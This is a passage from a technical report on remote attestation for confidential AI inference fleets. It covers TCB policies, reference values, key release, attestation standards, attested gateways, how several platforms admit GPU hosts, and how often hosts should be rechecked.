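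**An old TCB.** In Intel's sample token for a CPU and its GPUs, the GPU results are all good, but the processor's TCB status is OutOfDate, with six security advisories and a TCB date of 14 May 2025. The service still signed the token in June 2026. Its signature means that it evaluated the evidence, so the hook still has to read the result. Intel's tokens also have a field for policies that the evidence did not match, so even a token from a service that applies the operator's own rules can record a failure.

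Under a strict policy, this host fails step 5. To fix this, the owner has to install the new firmware and restart the server. If the update changed the main firmware, the owner must also register the platform with Intel again. According to Intel, the host then needs a new certificate before it can produce quotes at the new TCB level. Without that certificate, a host with every patch installed could still fail.

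### Where reference values come from

Steps 6 to 8 are only as reliable as the lists of accepted values they use. NVIDIA publishes accepted measurements for its GPU firmware and drivers. The cloud provider or whoever built the virtual firmware supplies the values for it. The operator's build system produces the values for the kernel and container images, and the team that releases a model supplies the digest of its weights.

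It is safer to calculate the values from the source code or release files on a separate machine than to copy them from a running server. Copying takes only a few minutes, but if an attacker has already altered the server, the operator would be adding the attacker's software to the approved list. After calculating the values, the operator should compare them with those from a test server. If they differ, either the calculation or the server is wrong, and somebody should find out which before going further.

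NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of a reference design for confidential AI servers, requires the operator to register a new software image's digest as a reference value before any server with that image can receive a production key. If the digest isn't registered first, healthy servers fail the check, and the operator may be tempted to switch it off as an emergency fix.

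Suppose a fleet has 3 approved firmware versions, 2 kernels and 4 images. A hook that matches one value for the whole machine needs an entry for every combination, or 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 entries. A hook that checks each component separately needs 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 entries.

| Change to the fleet | Whole-machine values | Per-component values |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 9 |
| Add a fifth image | 30 | 10 |
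| Then add a third kernel | 45 | 11 |
| Then split the fleet into five VM sizes with different ACPI tables | 225 | 16 |

Per-component matching is usually the better choice, and it makes withdrawals easier. At the starting point, dropping one kernel means deleting one per-component value instead of 12 whole-machine values. But per-component matching accepts all 24 combinations, including untested ones. A new firmware version may be safe only with a new kernel, for instance because only that kernel restricts the code in ACPI tables. The operator can add a rule against the unsafe pair, which is still much less work than listing the safe combinations.

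Allowlists also grow because people add entries for each release and rarely delete old ones. After two years of monthly images, an attacker could choose among 24 approved versions and install the one with the worst known flaw. An expiry date on each entry prevents this, since somebody then has to decide to keep an old version.

An operator may want a rule that accepts any container policy that forbids administrators from opening a command line. *TrustMee* (2026) points out that Trustee, an open-source verifier, can't apply such a rule without modification, because its rules receive only a digest of the container policy. The operator has to list the digest of every acceptable policy instead. TrustMee's design submits the policy along with the evidence and compares the policy's digest with a field in the hardware quote. The verifier can then apply the rule to a policy it has never seen before.

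### A local verifier or a vendor's service

Someone has to run the code that checks signatures and TCB levels. Intel lists several options for TDX: its own online service, a cloud company's service such as Microsoft Azure Attestation, a code library for building a verifier, and Trustee.

A verification service saves the operator from writing complicated code and keeping up with changes in the vendors' formats, but it also adds a dependency. When a host submits CPU and GPU evidence together, Intel's service normally sends the GPU part to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's returns no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. NVIDIA may also slow down requests from customers without an API key.

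Hosts already in the registry can keep working while the verification service is unavailable. The outage is more serious if a power failure restarts hundreds of servers, because none of them can register again until the service is back. A large fleet should therefore have a local verifier, at least as a backup. The backup has to apply the same rules as the main service, or an attacker could wait for an outage and then register a host that the main service would have refused.

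A local verifier gives the operator more freedom, including to choose unsafe settings. Intel says its library lets each relying party set its own grace period for old TCB levels. The library can also accept expired copies of Intel's version and revocation lists, returning a warning that the calling program can ignore. A hook that ignored the warning would keep admitting hosts through a long outage and would miss any revocation published since the copies expired.

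Oasis, the blockchain platform, has more cautious defaults. Its quote policy limits the age of TCB information to 30 days and sets a minimum number for Intel's TCB data, so a host can't rely on an old list in which its firmware still counted as current. The policy can also block whole processor families, and it rejects TDX quotes unless the operator has added TDX settings. Requiring an explicit setting is a good approach for hooks in general, because forgetting it causes a refusal that somebody will notice.

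### Strict and graced TCB policies

A strict policy accepts only current firmware, so it can refuse many hosts at once when Intel publishes a fix and raises the required level. Intel calls this a TCB recovery and aims for two a year. Intel's service applies the new level immediately, while a cloud company may need weeks to update its servers. Intel's *Platform TCB* describes statuses other than UpToDate as relatively common after a recovery, and suggests that a relying party may need to accept an old status within clear limits.

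One of its sample policies accepts a host if either its status is acceptable or its TCB date is less than seven months old. The seven months start on the date of the host's current TCB level. If Intel publishes one level on 1 January and the next on 1 July, a host that stays at the January level passes until 1 August, so its owner has one month to update. The host in Intel's sample token has a TCB date of 14 May 2025, so it would have failed from mid-December.

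According to a comment in the sample code, both conditions must be true, but the code accepts a host that meets either one, which matches the accompanying text. The date rule ignores the status, so a hook should check separately for Revoked status. Otherwise, a host with a recent date could pass even after Intel had stopped vouching for it.

Intel also shows how to reject particular advisories, which is probably the most useful addition to a grace period. If a flaw lets software on the host read a VM's memory, a partner who is slow to update has the access that the confidential VM was meant to prevent, so the operator can reject that advisory at once. If exploiting a flaw requires opening the server, the usual month may be fine in the operator's own locked building, but the period should be shorter on a partner's premises.

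### Refusing registration or withholding the key

An operator can also enforce the result through the key broker, which gives a host the key to the encrypted weights only if it passes attestation. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a company that spent millions of dollars training a model and wants to license it to a customer. The customer stores the encrypted weights on its own equipment, but the key goes only to an approved program in a confidential VM, so the customer can use the model but can't copy it.

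Withholding the key protects the weights even if somebody bypasses the hook or adds a false entry to the registry. It doesn't protect users' prompts, because a host with a registry entry but no key still receives them and can store them. Such a host can also produce replies with a different model. Withholding the key has no benefit for a model whose weights are public.

| Threat | Refuse registration | Withhold the key |
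|---|---|---|
| Impostor collects prompts | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
| Partner copies secret weights | Stops it only if the weights aren't on the server yet | Stops it |
| Attacker edits the registry | Doesn't stop it | Protects the weights only |
| Machine fails a later check | Can remove it | Too late, because the key is already in memory |

Most fleets with secret weights should do both. Step 8 requires the digest of the loaded weights, but the host can't load them without the key. One solution is to run the procedure twice. In the first round, the host must pass every check except the one on the weights, and it then gets the key but no registry entry. Its measured loader decrypts the weights, hashes them and extends RTMR3 with the digest. In the second round, which uses a fresh nonce, the hook also checks that digest before it registers the host.

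A key broker can also give a key to the wrong program. Many operators use Kubernetes, which groups containers into pods and runs them on machines called nodes. Confidential AI explains that in its main setup the attestation covers the node, because nobody knows at launch which containers will run there later. Pods on the same node therefore have the same launch measurement, and if the broker checked only that measurement, any pod could get every other pod's keys. To prevent this, the company's system also identifies the container and its start-up options, and gives no key to the same image started with different options. A registration hook for such a fleet has the same problem and needs the same additional evidence.

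Checking the application as well as the VM doesn't have to take much longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that in tests of its system, application-level attestation added about 1% to the time needed to attest the VM and GPU.

An operator should test that the checks refuse bad hosts as well as accept good ones. NVIDIA lists five negative tests, all of which must end in refusal: a modified image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired verification data, the wrong type of container runtime and an attempt to run a command inside a container. The operator should also test the failures above, since a registration hook that ignored the nonce would pass all five.

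### Standard formats

Without common formats, a hook needs separate code for each chip maker and each verifier. Several IETF standards and drafts cover different parts of the exchange.

| Format | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT) | Signed claims about a device | Standard, RFC 9711 |
| Measured component | One measured piece of software or hardware, for use in an EAT | Standard, RFC 10013 |
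| EAT Attestation Result (EAR) | A verifier's judgement | Draft, May 2026 |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | Reference values and endorsements | Draft, November 2026 |

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues) defines a token encoded as either JSON, which is readable text, or CBOR, which is compact binary data. Frost, Fossati and colleagues (2026) add a standard way to describe each measured component inside it. Tokens that share this format can still contain different fields. Intel's sample token refers to an EAT profile, but many of its field names are specific to TDX or NVIDIA, so a hook that can read it couldn't necessarily read an equivalent token for an AMD server.

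EAR is meant to reduce this problem by translating the results into common terms. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines four possible ratings for each part of a device: affirming, warning, contraindicated (the verifier found a problem) and none. The overall rating can't be better than the worst part's. For example, if seven GPUs are affirming and one has a warning, the server can't be rated affirming. The format also has a field for the policies the verifier applied, which helps when somebody later asks why a host passed.

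A hook that reads only the overall rating can admit a server whose software has not been rated. The draft gives the example of a server with Arm's version of a confidential VM. The verifier rates the VM as affirming because it recognises it, but doesn't rate the VM's software, so the hook would admit the VM whatever software it ran. The draft explains that a platform's verifier may not have reference values for the customer's software, in which case the relying party has to finish the evaluation. The hook should list the categories it needs and refuse a host if any of them is unrated.

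EAR also has separate fields for two nonces, one to show that the verifier's result is fresh and one to show that the host's evidence is fresh. A hook that checked only the result's nonce could accept a new result based on old evidence.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (CoRIM; Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) deals with the verifier's input. It observes that no single company knows the right values for a whole machine, so ideally whoever knows a component best supplies the values for it. The verifier checks each manifest's origin, compares its contents with the evidence and adds the matching values to its description of the machine. This approach suits per-component matching well.

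A CoRIM file can also give a minimum security version instead of a list of exact hashes, so one entry covers a firmware version and all later ones. This keeps the list short, but the operator accepts future versions before anyone has tested them. A companion format lists the sources of reference values that are currently active, which gives suppliers a standard way to retire old ones. On 1 November, CoRIM was in the IETF working group's last call, the final round of comments before the group passes a draft on.

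### Trust in the hook and the gateway

An attacker can admit any machine by controlling the hook, editing the reference values, or using the key that signs the hosts' certificates. The gateway is just as sensitive, because it normally decrypts every prompt before choosing a host. If it is compromised, it can leak every prompt even when every server presents valid evidence.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites a study of 428 commodity routers for language models. The study found that some routers inserted malicious code into tool calls, the instructions a model uses to operate other software, and that some accessed planted login details.

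Running the gateway in a TEE lets users check it in much the same way as the hook checks a host. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built such a router, called AEGIS, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the router's source code and records its measurement in a public log. The log makes it hard to show different users different versions.
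2. A user, or the user's coding agent, reviews the code, builds it and stores the resulting measurement.
3. A small program on the user's computer sends the router a nonce. It checks the signature, debug mode, measurement, nonce and TLS certificate.
4. Only then does it send the prompt. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged to a provider.

The operator's ordinary software still handles accounts and billing, and chooses a provider by name. The address behind each name is part of the measured program, so the operator can't redirect a prompt to their own server. This division keeps the trusted code to 851 lines. The researchers planted ten faults in a small test version to find out whether ordinary tools could review the trusted code. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. Neither raised a false alarm about the clean version, but planted faults may be easier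 to find than accidental ones.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. About 2 milliseconds of that came from the enclave and the user's checking program. A 4-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds longer. The added time is small compared with a reply that takes a second or more.

The design still lets the operator see the size and timing of the encrypted messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. The quote covers the enclave's TLS certificate but not the secrets of the individual connection, so an attacker who stole the certificate's private key could probably carry out a relay attack. An ordinary provider also still receives the prompt in readable form.

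A fleet gateway must also handle hosts that come and go every day. Wang and Tian keep the routing rules outside the measured program, so users don't have to approve a new version each time an address is added. The operator signs one set of rules, the user supplies another, and the program in the TEE allows only what both permit. For example, a user might require provider A and allow provider B only after a timeout. After routing a request, the program signs a record of the route, which the user's software checks against the rules. Their prototype completed 30 live requests, so there is little evidence yet of how it would behave in a large service.

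The measurement of such a program, including a registration hook, doesn't show which rules it applied to a given request. An attested hook with a malicious list of reference values would still have the expected measurement while admitting hosts it should reject. Its evidence should therefore also include a hash of the current policy and reference values.

Wang and Tian also limit the operator's power in a way that a fleet could copy. Their operator publishes a signed list of gateway versions, but each user keeps a separate list of acceptable versions that the operator can't add to. If a fleet's users or model owners kept their own lists of approved host software, an attacker who took over the hook could shut out good hosts but couldn't get unapproved software accepted. However, every user has to approve each update or trust an auditor to do it for them.

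Neither system yet connects an attested gateway to attested model servers. Xie and colleagues propose this as future work. The router would require evidence from the next machine and forward prompts only if that machine's measurement was on an approved list. In a private fleet, the registration hook already produces much of what such a router would need, namely a list of hosts with verified measurements and a certificate for each host's key.

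## How existing AI and cloud systems admit hosts

Several companies already withhold keys, data or work from a server until it passes attestation. Chutes and Targon run AI models on GPU servers owned by strangers. Constellation, from Edgeless Systems, builds Kubernetes clusters out of confidential VMs. NVIDIA FLARE lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, and Google checks the machines in its own data centres. Each system performs only some of the registration hook's ten checks, often because of who owns the machines.

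### Unlocking the disk on a stranger's server

Anyone can contribute a server to Chutes, and the owners, called miners, stay anonymous. An owner can open the case, copy the disk or replace the kernel. Chutes therefore supplies a VM image with an encrypted root disk and keeps the passphrase. Its engineer Timon Agar describes the boot in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*:

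1. The owner starts the image as a TDX VM. The boot chain measures the initrd into the RTMRs.
2. A script in the initrd connects to Chutes and submits a quote.
3. Chutes compares the RTMRs with its accepted values. If they match, it sends the passphrase.
4. The script unlocks the disk and the boot continues.

If the owner edits the script, the measurement changes and the disk stays locked. The unedited script produces a running server that the owner can't log in to.

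Agar lists separate keys for each VM as future work, so the VMs seem to share one passphrase. A leak would be serious because, according to Agar, the RTMRs cover the initrd but not the contents of the root disk. An owner with the passphrase could therefore rewrite the disk and probably still pass attestation.

Targon, a network run by Manifold Labs, creates a different disk key for every VM. Patidar and colleagues explain that Targon's image service copies a standard Ubuntu system, encrypts the copy with a random key and calculates the TDX measurement the VM should produce. The service stores the key and the measurement together in a key broker, which releases the key only to a VM with that measurement.

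When a VM first passes, the broker also records its IP address and refuses later requests from any other address, to stop an owner from copying the disk to a second machine. But two servers behind one router can share an IP address, so the owner could perhaps start the copy on another server behind the same router. An honest owner whose address changes permanently loses the VM and has to request a new one. Comparing the processor's platform identity, as the hook does, would avoid both problems.

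### From a booted server to a workload

Chutes checks a server again when its owner adds it to the network, and once more for each workload. A deployment has to prove that it is running in the intended VM with the intended GPUs. According to Chutes' security documentation, the validator, a central service, sends a nonce and receives a TDX quote and an NVIDIA report. It compares the measurements with a stored "golden" configuration. If they match, the server gets a single-use token to launch the workload. After further checks on the files and Python code, the workload gets a key for decrypting requests.

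Every server runs its own small Kubernetes cluster inside the VM. Agar's team decided against joining them into one cluster because a compromised server might then have reached the others. The team also rejected existing software for managing many clusters because it required administrator access to each. Chutes gives server owners only restricted credentials, which don't let them open a command line in a container. Owners can read some logs while a public model warms up, but not once it starts serving users.

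A policy program inside the cluster accepts only container images that Chutes has built and signed. It also refuses containers that would run with administrator rights or unapproved access to the host's disks. Old images still have valid signatures, so the validator decides which versions may launch.

Chutes spot-checks the model weights. The validator picks a random position in the model's files, and the host must return the SHA-256 hash of the data there. A completely different model should fail the first challenge, but a small change is harder to catch. If 1% of a file differs, a short random slice misses the change about 99% of the time, so the host has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of passing 100 challenges and a less than 1% chance of passing 500.

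Chutes' challenge reads files on the disk, so a dishonest host could keep the correct files there while running a cheaper model from memory. Chutes' claim that this scheme makes it computationally infeasible to serve other weights is therefore too strong. On a confidential VM, the signed image and restricted credentials have to prevent this substitution. Chutes also adds a hash to each token of a reply and says the hash is tied to the exact model version, but the component that adds it is closed source.

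A booted server on Targon must pass attestation about every 72 minutes. A validator sends a nonce, and the server returns a quote with the GPU evidence nested inside it. If everything matches, Targon marks the server as live, which lets it join a private network and receive work as a Kubernetes node. If anything fails, Targon marks the server as offline and moves its workloads elsewhere.

Targon has many independent validators, but its key broker alone decides which servers to admit. The validators have no access keys for Intel's verification service, so they forward the evidence to the broker, which sends the quote to Intel and checks the answer. Patidar and colleagues don't list the broker as a trusted component, although an attacker who controlled it could release every disk key and approve any server.

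### What Chutes' users still have to trust

Agar calls "trustless" computing a direction more than a destination. Chutes' users still have to trust Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, the vendor's verification service and the encryption. Agar also lists four unfinished tasks: reproducible builds, measurements of files opened inside the VM, separate disk keys, and tools for users to check the evidence themselves.

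Agar reports in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* that Chutes has since moved every active model into confidential VMs, moved its own validator into VMs with SEV-SNP, and admitted its first servers with B200 and B300 GPUs. None of the four unfinished items appears in the announcement, and other accounts of them conflict.

- **Reproducible builds.** Agar's *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes them as already available. A customer can settle the question by rebuilding the image and comparing the measurements.
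- **Files inside the VM.** The security documentation describes a signed list of every file as part of the evidence, but elsewhere on the same page public access to that list is still in the future tense.
- **Disk keys.** Nothing in the company's later posts shows that each VM now has its own.
- **Tools for users.** Chutes publishes the RTMR values and GPU configurations it accepts, and customers can request live evidence. Chutes' *Private inference* warns that a well-formed response isn't yet a verified one. The customer still has to check the quote's signature with Intel's verification tools.

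The same page listed 18 models on 8 November 2026, eight of them without "TEE" in their names. Chutes tells customers to ignore the names and read a separate catalogue field, so the names don't show whether the move to confidential VMs is still complete.

Customers who buy through a reseller may receive less attestation evidence. In May 2026 the public registry *Is private inference real yet?* tested two models that the reseller RedPill served through Chutes. The nonce, the TDX quote and the link to an encryption key all passed, but the evidence included no GPU result and no hash of the application's configuration. Chutes offers GPU evidence through its own service, so the reseller's format may be causing the gap.

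Chutes also has an optional mode in which the user's software encrypts the prompt to a key inside the VM. The quote's report data is a hash of the user's nonce and that key. The quote isn't tied to a particular TLS connection, but a machine that relays the messages can't decrypt them without the VM's private key. This mode protects the prompt only if the user checks the quote, which Chutes also treats as optional.

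The link matters for the company's planned CPU-only servers, which customers would log in to over SSH, a protocol for remote command lines. Without it, an owner could pass the attestation request to a genuine VM and then redirect the login to an unprotected machine. Agar's remedy is to include the VM's SSH key in the attested data and have the customer's software accept only that key. This work was unfinished at the time of the announcement.

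### Joining a cluster or a training job

Constellation decides whether to admit a node when the node tries to join. Its JoinService runs inside the cluster, and a new node connects to it over attested TLS with attestation evidence in the certificate. According to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation*, on Amazon's cloud the JoinService checks an SEV-SNP report and the PCRs of a virtual TPM. The operator can set minimum firmware versions. Unlike Keylime's registrar, the JoinService refuses a node that fails these checks.

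The administrator's command-line tool checks the first node because there is no cluster yet to do it. The tool then stores the accepted measurements in the cluster, and the JoinService checks every later node against them. An upgrade replaces these measurements, so a node with the old image can no longer join. An administrator with the right credentials could presumably also replace them with bad ones.

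After setup, each node extends PCR 15 with the cluster's identifier. If someone then tries to move the node to another cluster, that cluster's JoinService rejects it because the register no longer has its starting value. A restart normally clears the register, so this protection probably lasts only until then.

Users can't recompute the PCRs that Amazon's firmware fills, and Constellation enforces only stable values by default. It is unclear whether Constellation has the relay flaw found in other attested TLS products; SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Edgeless's Contrast but not Constellation.

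NVIDIA FLARE separates registration from verification. According to NVFlare's *Confidential Computing*, it works like this:

1. When a client starts, it generates a token with evidence about its hardware.
2. The client registers with the server and includes the token. The server stores it.
3. When a job is ready, the server checks the tokens of the clients chosen for it.
4. If they all pass, the server sends them to those clients, which check one another and the server. A client that doesn't trust the others can decline.
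5. The scheduler runs the job if enough clients and resources remain.

A client with unacceptable evidence can therefore be on the server's list. This does little harm in FLARE, because registration alone doesn't give the client a model or data. Registering hosts before verifying their evidence would be dangerous in a serving fleet whose gateway sends prompts to every host on the list.

The delay between the first and third steps is another weakness, because an attacker could alter the machine during it. The documentation mentions neither a nonce nor an expiry time, so it is unclear whether the server would detect the change. FLARE's mutual checks are still worth copying, because a partner who lends a host to a fleet, or a company that lends its weights, also has reason to ask for evidence about the gateway.

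### Google's check before each job

Google owns its machines, so it can keep a detailed record of each one. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes servers with several roots of trust, such as one that measures what the main processor boots and another for a network card. A signed policy for each server lists every root of trust's unique identity, expected firmware and physical position in the machine, along with the expected boot measurements.

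Before Google's job scheduler gives a server any work, it sends each of the server's roots of trust a nonce and compares the signed responses with a policy. A server that passes gets jobs, user data and short-lived credentials for Google's internal services. The baseboard management controller carries the messages but can't forge the responses, because it doesn't have the signing keys.

Google stores each server's policy on the server itself, so the scheduler can keep working when a central database is down. An attacker on the server can't edit the policy without breaking its signature, and a revocation number lets the scheduler reject an old policy. The attacker also can't substitute another server's policy, because it would list the wrong hardware identities.

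Google has found that most failures come from faulty software updates. Its systems automatically reinstall failed machines and halt any update that causes a growing number of failures. A fleet operator could use the results of a registration hook to do the same.

This design protects Google itself. Its counterpart for AI users is Private AI Compute, which runs models on TPUs. According to Google's November 2025 technical brief, quoted in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a node receives credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values". Google's TPU servers therefore go through attestation, but a customer who can't see the reference values still has to trust Google about the result.

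### What each system leaves out

| System | Evidence | Verifier | GPUs | Weights | Repeated? | What the host gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | TDX quote, GPU report | Chutes | Yes | Random slices of the files | On joining and for each workload | Disk passphrase, then workloads |
| Targon | TDX quote with nested GPU report | Targon's key broker and Intel's service | Yes | Not mentioned | About every 72 minutes | Disk key, then workloads |
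| NVIDIA FLARE | SEV-SNP, TDX, GPU or Azure container evidence | Server, then the other clients | Yes, if configured | Not mentioned | Before each job, with stored tokens | A place in the job |
| Constellation | On Amazon's cloud, SEV-SNP report and virtual TPM | JoinService | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Users can ask for new evidence; no schedule mentioned | Membership of the cluster |
| Google's machines | Signed answers from each root of trust | Job scheduler | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Before new work | Credentials, jobs and data |

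The next table compares the systems with the registration hook. The last column lists checks that the published descriptions neither confirm nor rule out, so a system may well perform some of them.

| System | Checks it omits or replaces | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Chutes | Inventory of known hardware; digest of the complete weights | Minimum TCB; whether the quote covers the GPU report |
| Targon | Hardware inventory, replaced by an IP address | Debug mode; accepted TCB statuses; link to the connection; image and weights digests |
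| NVIDIA FLARE | Verification at registration | Nonce; link to the connection; minimum TCB; inventory |
| Constellation | GPUs, weights and inventory don't appear among its checks | Nonce; debug mode |
| Google's machines | Debug mode and TCB of a confidential VM, since the check covers the physical machine | GPUs; link to the connection; weights |

None of the five describes requiring a host to pass a check on a digest of the complete weights before it is admitted. This is understandable for general-purpose systems, which admit a machine before anyone has decided which model it will run. An operator who builds a serving fleet on Constellation or Google's design would have to add that check when the model loads and keep the host out of the gateway's registry until the check passes.

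The inventory is harder to add on Chutes or Targon, because anonymous owners have no delivery notes to compare. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that other networks added lists of approved operators after researchers extracted signing keys from processors in 2025. For rented machines, a cloud company can help confirm who owns the hardware. Flashbots, which runs services in TEEs, looks up the processor identifier from a TDX quote in a public Google registry to check whether the machine belongs to Google.

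Even a complete list of checks is useless if a server skips them. HD Moore's bait prompts uncovered a breach of a Phala server that, Miller reports, was running in a developer bypass mode. Operators can prevent hosts in such a mode from receiving users' prompts by giving test servers separate keys and a separate registry.

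## Rechecking and removing registered hosts

A quote describes a machine at the moment the hardware signs the quote. A minute after a host passes all ten checks, an attacker could exploit a bug in its serving program or an engineer could install a new driver, and the registry entry would stay the same. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, a practitioner's post, complains that most companies place a host inside the trusted network once and leave it there, whatever happens to it afterwards.

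### What new evidence reveals

Asking a host for fresh evidence catches some of these changes but not others.

| Change after registration | Does new evidence reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Restart of a physical server | Yes, the TPM's reset count rises |
| VM restarted from another image | Yes, the measurements differ |
| New program file on a host with Linux IMA | Yes, if the policy covers the file |
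| New model | Yes, if the loader records each digest |
| New security advisory for unchanged firmware | Yes, the same evidence gets a worse result |
| Exploit that exists only in memory | No |
| Weights altered in memory | No |

The attacker at NEAR AI got in through an administrator function of approved software. If the malicious code stayed in memory, the host would have passed attestation even with a new quote every minute.

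Regular restarts help against such intruders. On a host with measured boot and a read-only system disk, code that exists only in memory disappears at the next restart. Restarting each host daily would limit each break-in to 24 hours, although the intruder could use the same bug to get back in.

### When to check again

The simplest option is a periodic challenge, in which the hook sends a new nonce and repeats its checks. Keylime polls hosts continuously by default. When a host fails a check, the verifier sends a revocation message, and agents on other hosts can then cut off the failed host's access to their resources. This is useful if hosts connect to one another directly, because deleting an entry from the gateway's registry doesn't stop that traffic.

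An attacker might try to run a bad image between two challenges and restart the approved one in time for the second. The TPM's reset count exposes this. On a confidential VM, the restart also destroys the private key for the host's certificate.

With short-lived credentials, a host must present new evidence before its certificate expires. Otherwise, the gateway stops accepting the host, even if a revocation message gets lost. The gateway must also close the host's open connections when the certificate expires, since TLS checks a certificate only during the handshake.

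The hook can also recheck a host after events such as a restart, a driver update or a security alert. This catches planned changes within seconds, but it misses changes that attackers make without triggering such an event. Finally, the hook can check a host before each new workload, as Google and Chutes do. In a serving fleet, this check runs whenever the operator assigns the host another model. Most fleets need periodic challenges and at least one of the other methods.

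### The exposure window

Suppose the hook challenges every host every 10 minutes and takes 5 seconds to verify the answer. Each gateway keeps its copy of the registry for up to 60 seconds. In the worst case, someone alters the host just after it has signed its evidence, and the host keeps receiving traffic for

10 min + 5 s + 60 s = 11 min 5 s

For a change at a random moment, the average delay is half the interval plus half the cache time, or 5 minutes 35 seconds. Both figures apply only to changes that new evidence reveals.

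They also assume that the host answers. An attacker would do better to stay silent than to submit proof of tampering. If the hook allows 2 minutes for an answer and treats silence as a failure, the longest exposure is 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 minutes.

With *N* hosts, each checked every *T* seconds, the hook starts *N*/*T* checks per second, so the rate grows in proportion to the fleet. The table assumes eight GPUs per host.

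| Hosts | Interval | Checks per second | Checks in progress at once | GPU reports per second | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 min | 0.17 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 11 min 5 s |
| 1,000 | 10 min | 1.7 | 8 | 13 | 11 min 5 s |
| 1,000 | 1 min | 17 | 83 | 133 | 2 min 5 s |
| 10,000 | 1 min | 167 | 833 | 1,333 | 2 min 5 s |

Shortening the recheck interval from 10 minutes to 1 minute requires ten times as many checks but makes the longest exposure only about five times shorter, because the gateway's cache accounts for almost half of the remaining exposure. Having the registry push removals to the gateways would eliminate most of the cache's one-minute delay with little overhead. The hook should also spread out its challenges so that a thousand hosts don't answer at once.

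### MITRE's draft framework

No settled standard exists for how often to recheck a host. In July 2026 the American non-profit MITRE (2026) released a proposal with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary and the University of Kansas. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence into three layers: the platform, the software image and the running system. A host presents evidence for the first two mainly at boot or deployment, and for the third at regular intervals.

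The document is a public review draft, version 0.9.6. The draft's web page, MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, gave 31 August as the deadline for comments, and no final version seems to have followed. Both companies sell products in this area, so they have a commercial interest in frequent checks.

The draft requires a configurable interval between checks and recommends 60 seconds by default. The system must publish the interval so a relying party can judge how old a result may be. A restart begins a new session with no inherited trust, and a failure in any layer cancels earlier positive statements about the host. The draft also says systems should support checks on demand.

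The recommended rule is to fail a host after two challenge intervals without a response. With 10-minute challenges and a 60-second cache, an attacker who stops responding could keep receiving traffic for 21 minutes, compared with 13 under the stricter rule above. Spina and colleagues recommend that credentials between services last at most two to three intervals, so a fleet with 10-minute challenges should issue certificates for 20 to 30 minutes instead of an hour.

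Besides repeated quotes, the runtime layer includes a monitor that checks for changes to important kernel tables and for unexpected kernel modules. It also tracks which programs start and which addresses they contact. This could catch an intruder who opens a command line on a serving host. According to the draft, though, the monitor won't catch attacks that change only data in memory. Those probably include attacks that alter model weights.

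The program that checks this evidence runs inside the TEE or next to it, and sends only its signed result off the host. This keeps private details there and avoids sending gigabytes of kernel data every minute. But if the program runs in the same VM as the serving software, an attacker who controls the kernel may be able to make it report a pass. The draft also allows the safer option of running the program with higher privileges than the kernel it checks.

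For AI workloads, the draft adds these controls:

| Item | Control | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Verify them during decryption and record the digest | Old weights encrypted with the same key also decrypt, so the hook must still compare the digest |
| GPUs | Require a report from each GPU; one failure fails the server | This part is guidance, without a fixed protocol |
| System prompts and filter rules | Hash the files as they load | The image digest has to cover rules written into program code |
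| External documents and databases | Sign a list of permitted sources and flag other connections | The monitor doesn't inspect traffic on permitted connections |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | Accept signals from outside monitoring tools | No evidence format exists yet |

### Refusing a host or allowing a grace period

A healthy host can fail a recheck because of an update, a decision by a chip maker or an outage elsewhere. The operator should decide in advance which failures allow a grace period.

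| Event | Effect of refusing at once | Effect of a grace period | Usually better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned update | Removes every host that hasn't updated | Old software passes for longer | Grace period with an end date |
| TCB recovery | May remove the whole fleet | Leaves a known flaw open | Grace period, unless the host's owner could exploit the flaw |
| Revoked key | Removes the affected hosts | Lets an attacker keep forging evidence | Refusal |
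| Verifier outage | Removes healthy hosts as their certificates expire | Some changes go unnoticed | Short grace period for existing hosts only |

For a planned update, the operator adds the new reference values, then updates a few hosts and watches them. If they pass, the operator updates the rest in batches and then deletes the old values. If 50 hosts in a fleet of 1,000 can be offline at a time and each update takes 2 hours, the 20 batches take 40 hours, so the old values have to remain valid for about two days.

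A firmware update can also lock a host out of its own disk, because operators often have the TPM lock the disk key to particular PCR values. Wisehart describes a TPM command, TPM2_PolicyAuthorize, that lets the TPM accept new values if an authorised key has signed them. The operator can sign the values before the update, but should keep the signing key off the host, where an attacker could use it to approve bad values.

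### When a whole fleet is out of date

After a TCB recovery, hosts that passed attestation can all become OutOfDate within a day, even if nothing on them has changed. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed flaws in TDX modules for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and several Xeon 6 models. The most serious could let a privileged attacker on the host read and alter protected data, though Intel considers the attack highly complex.

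Intel builds a long delay into the data that local verifiers download. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives two dates for each recovery:

| TCB recovery | Available on request | Default for all verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

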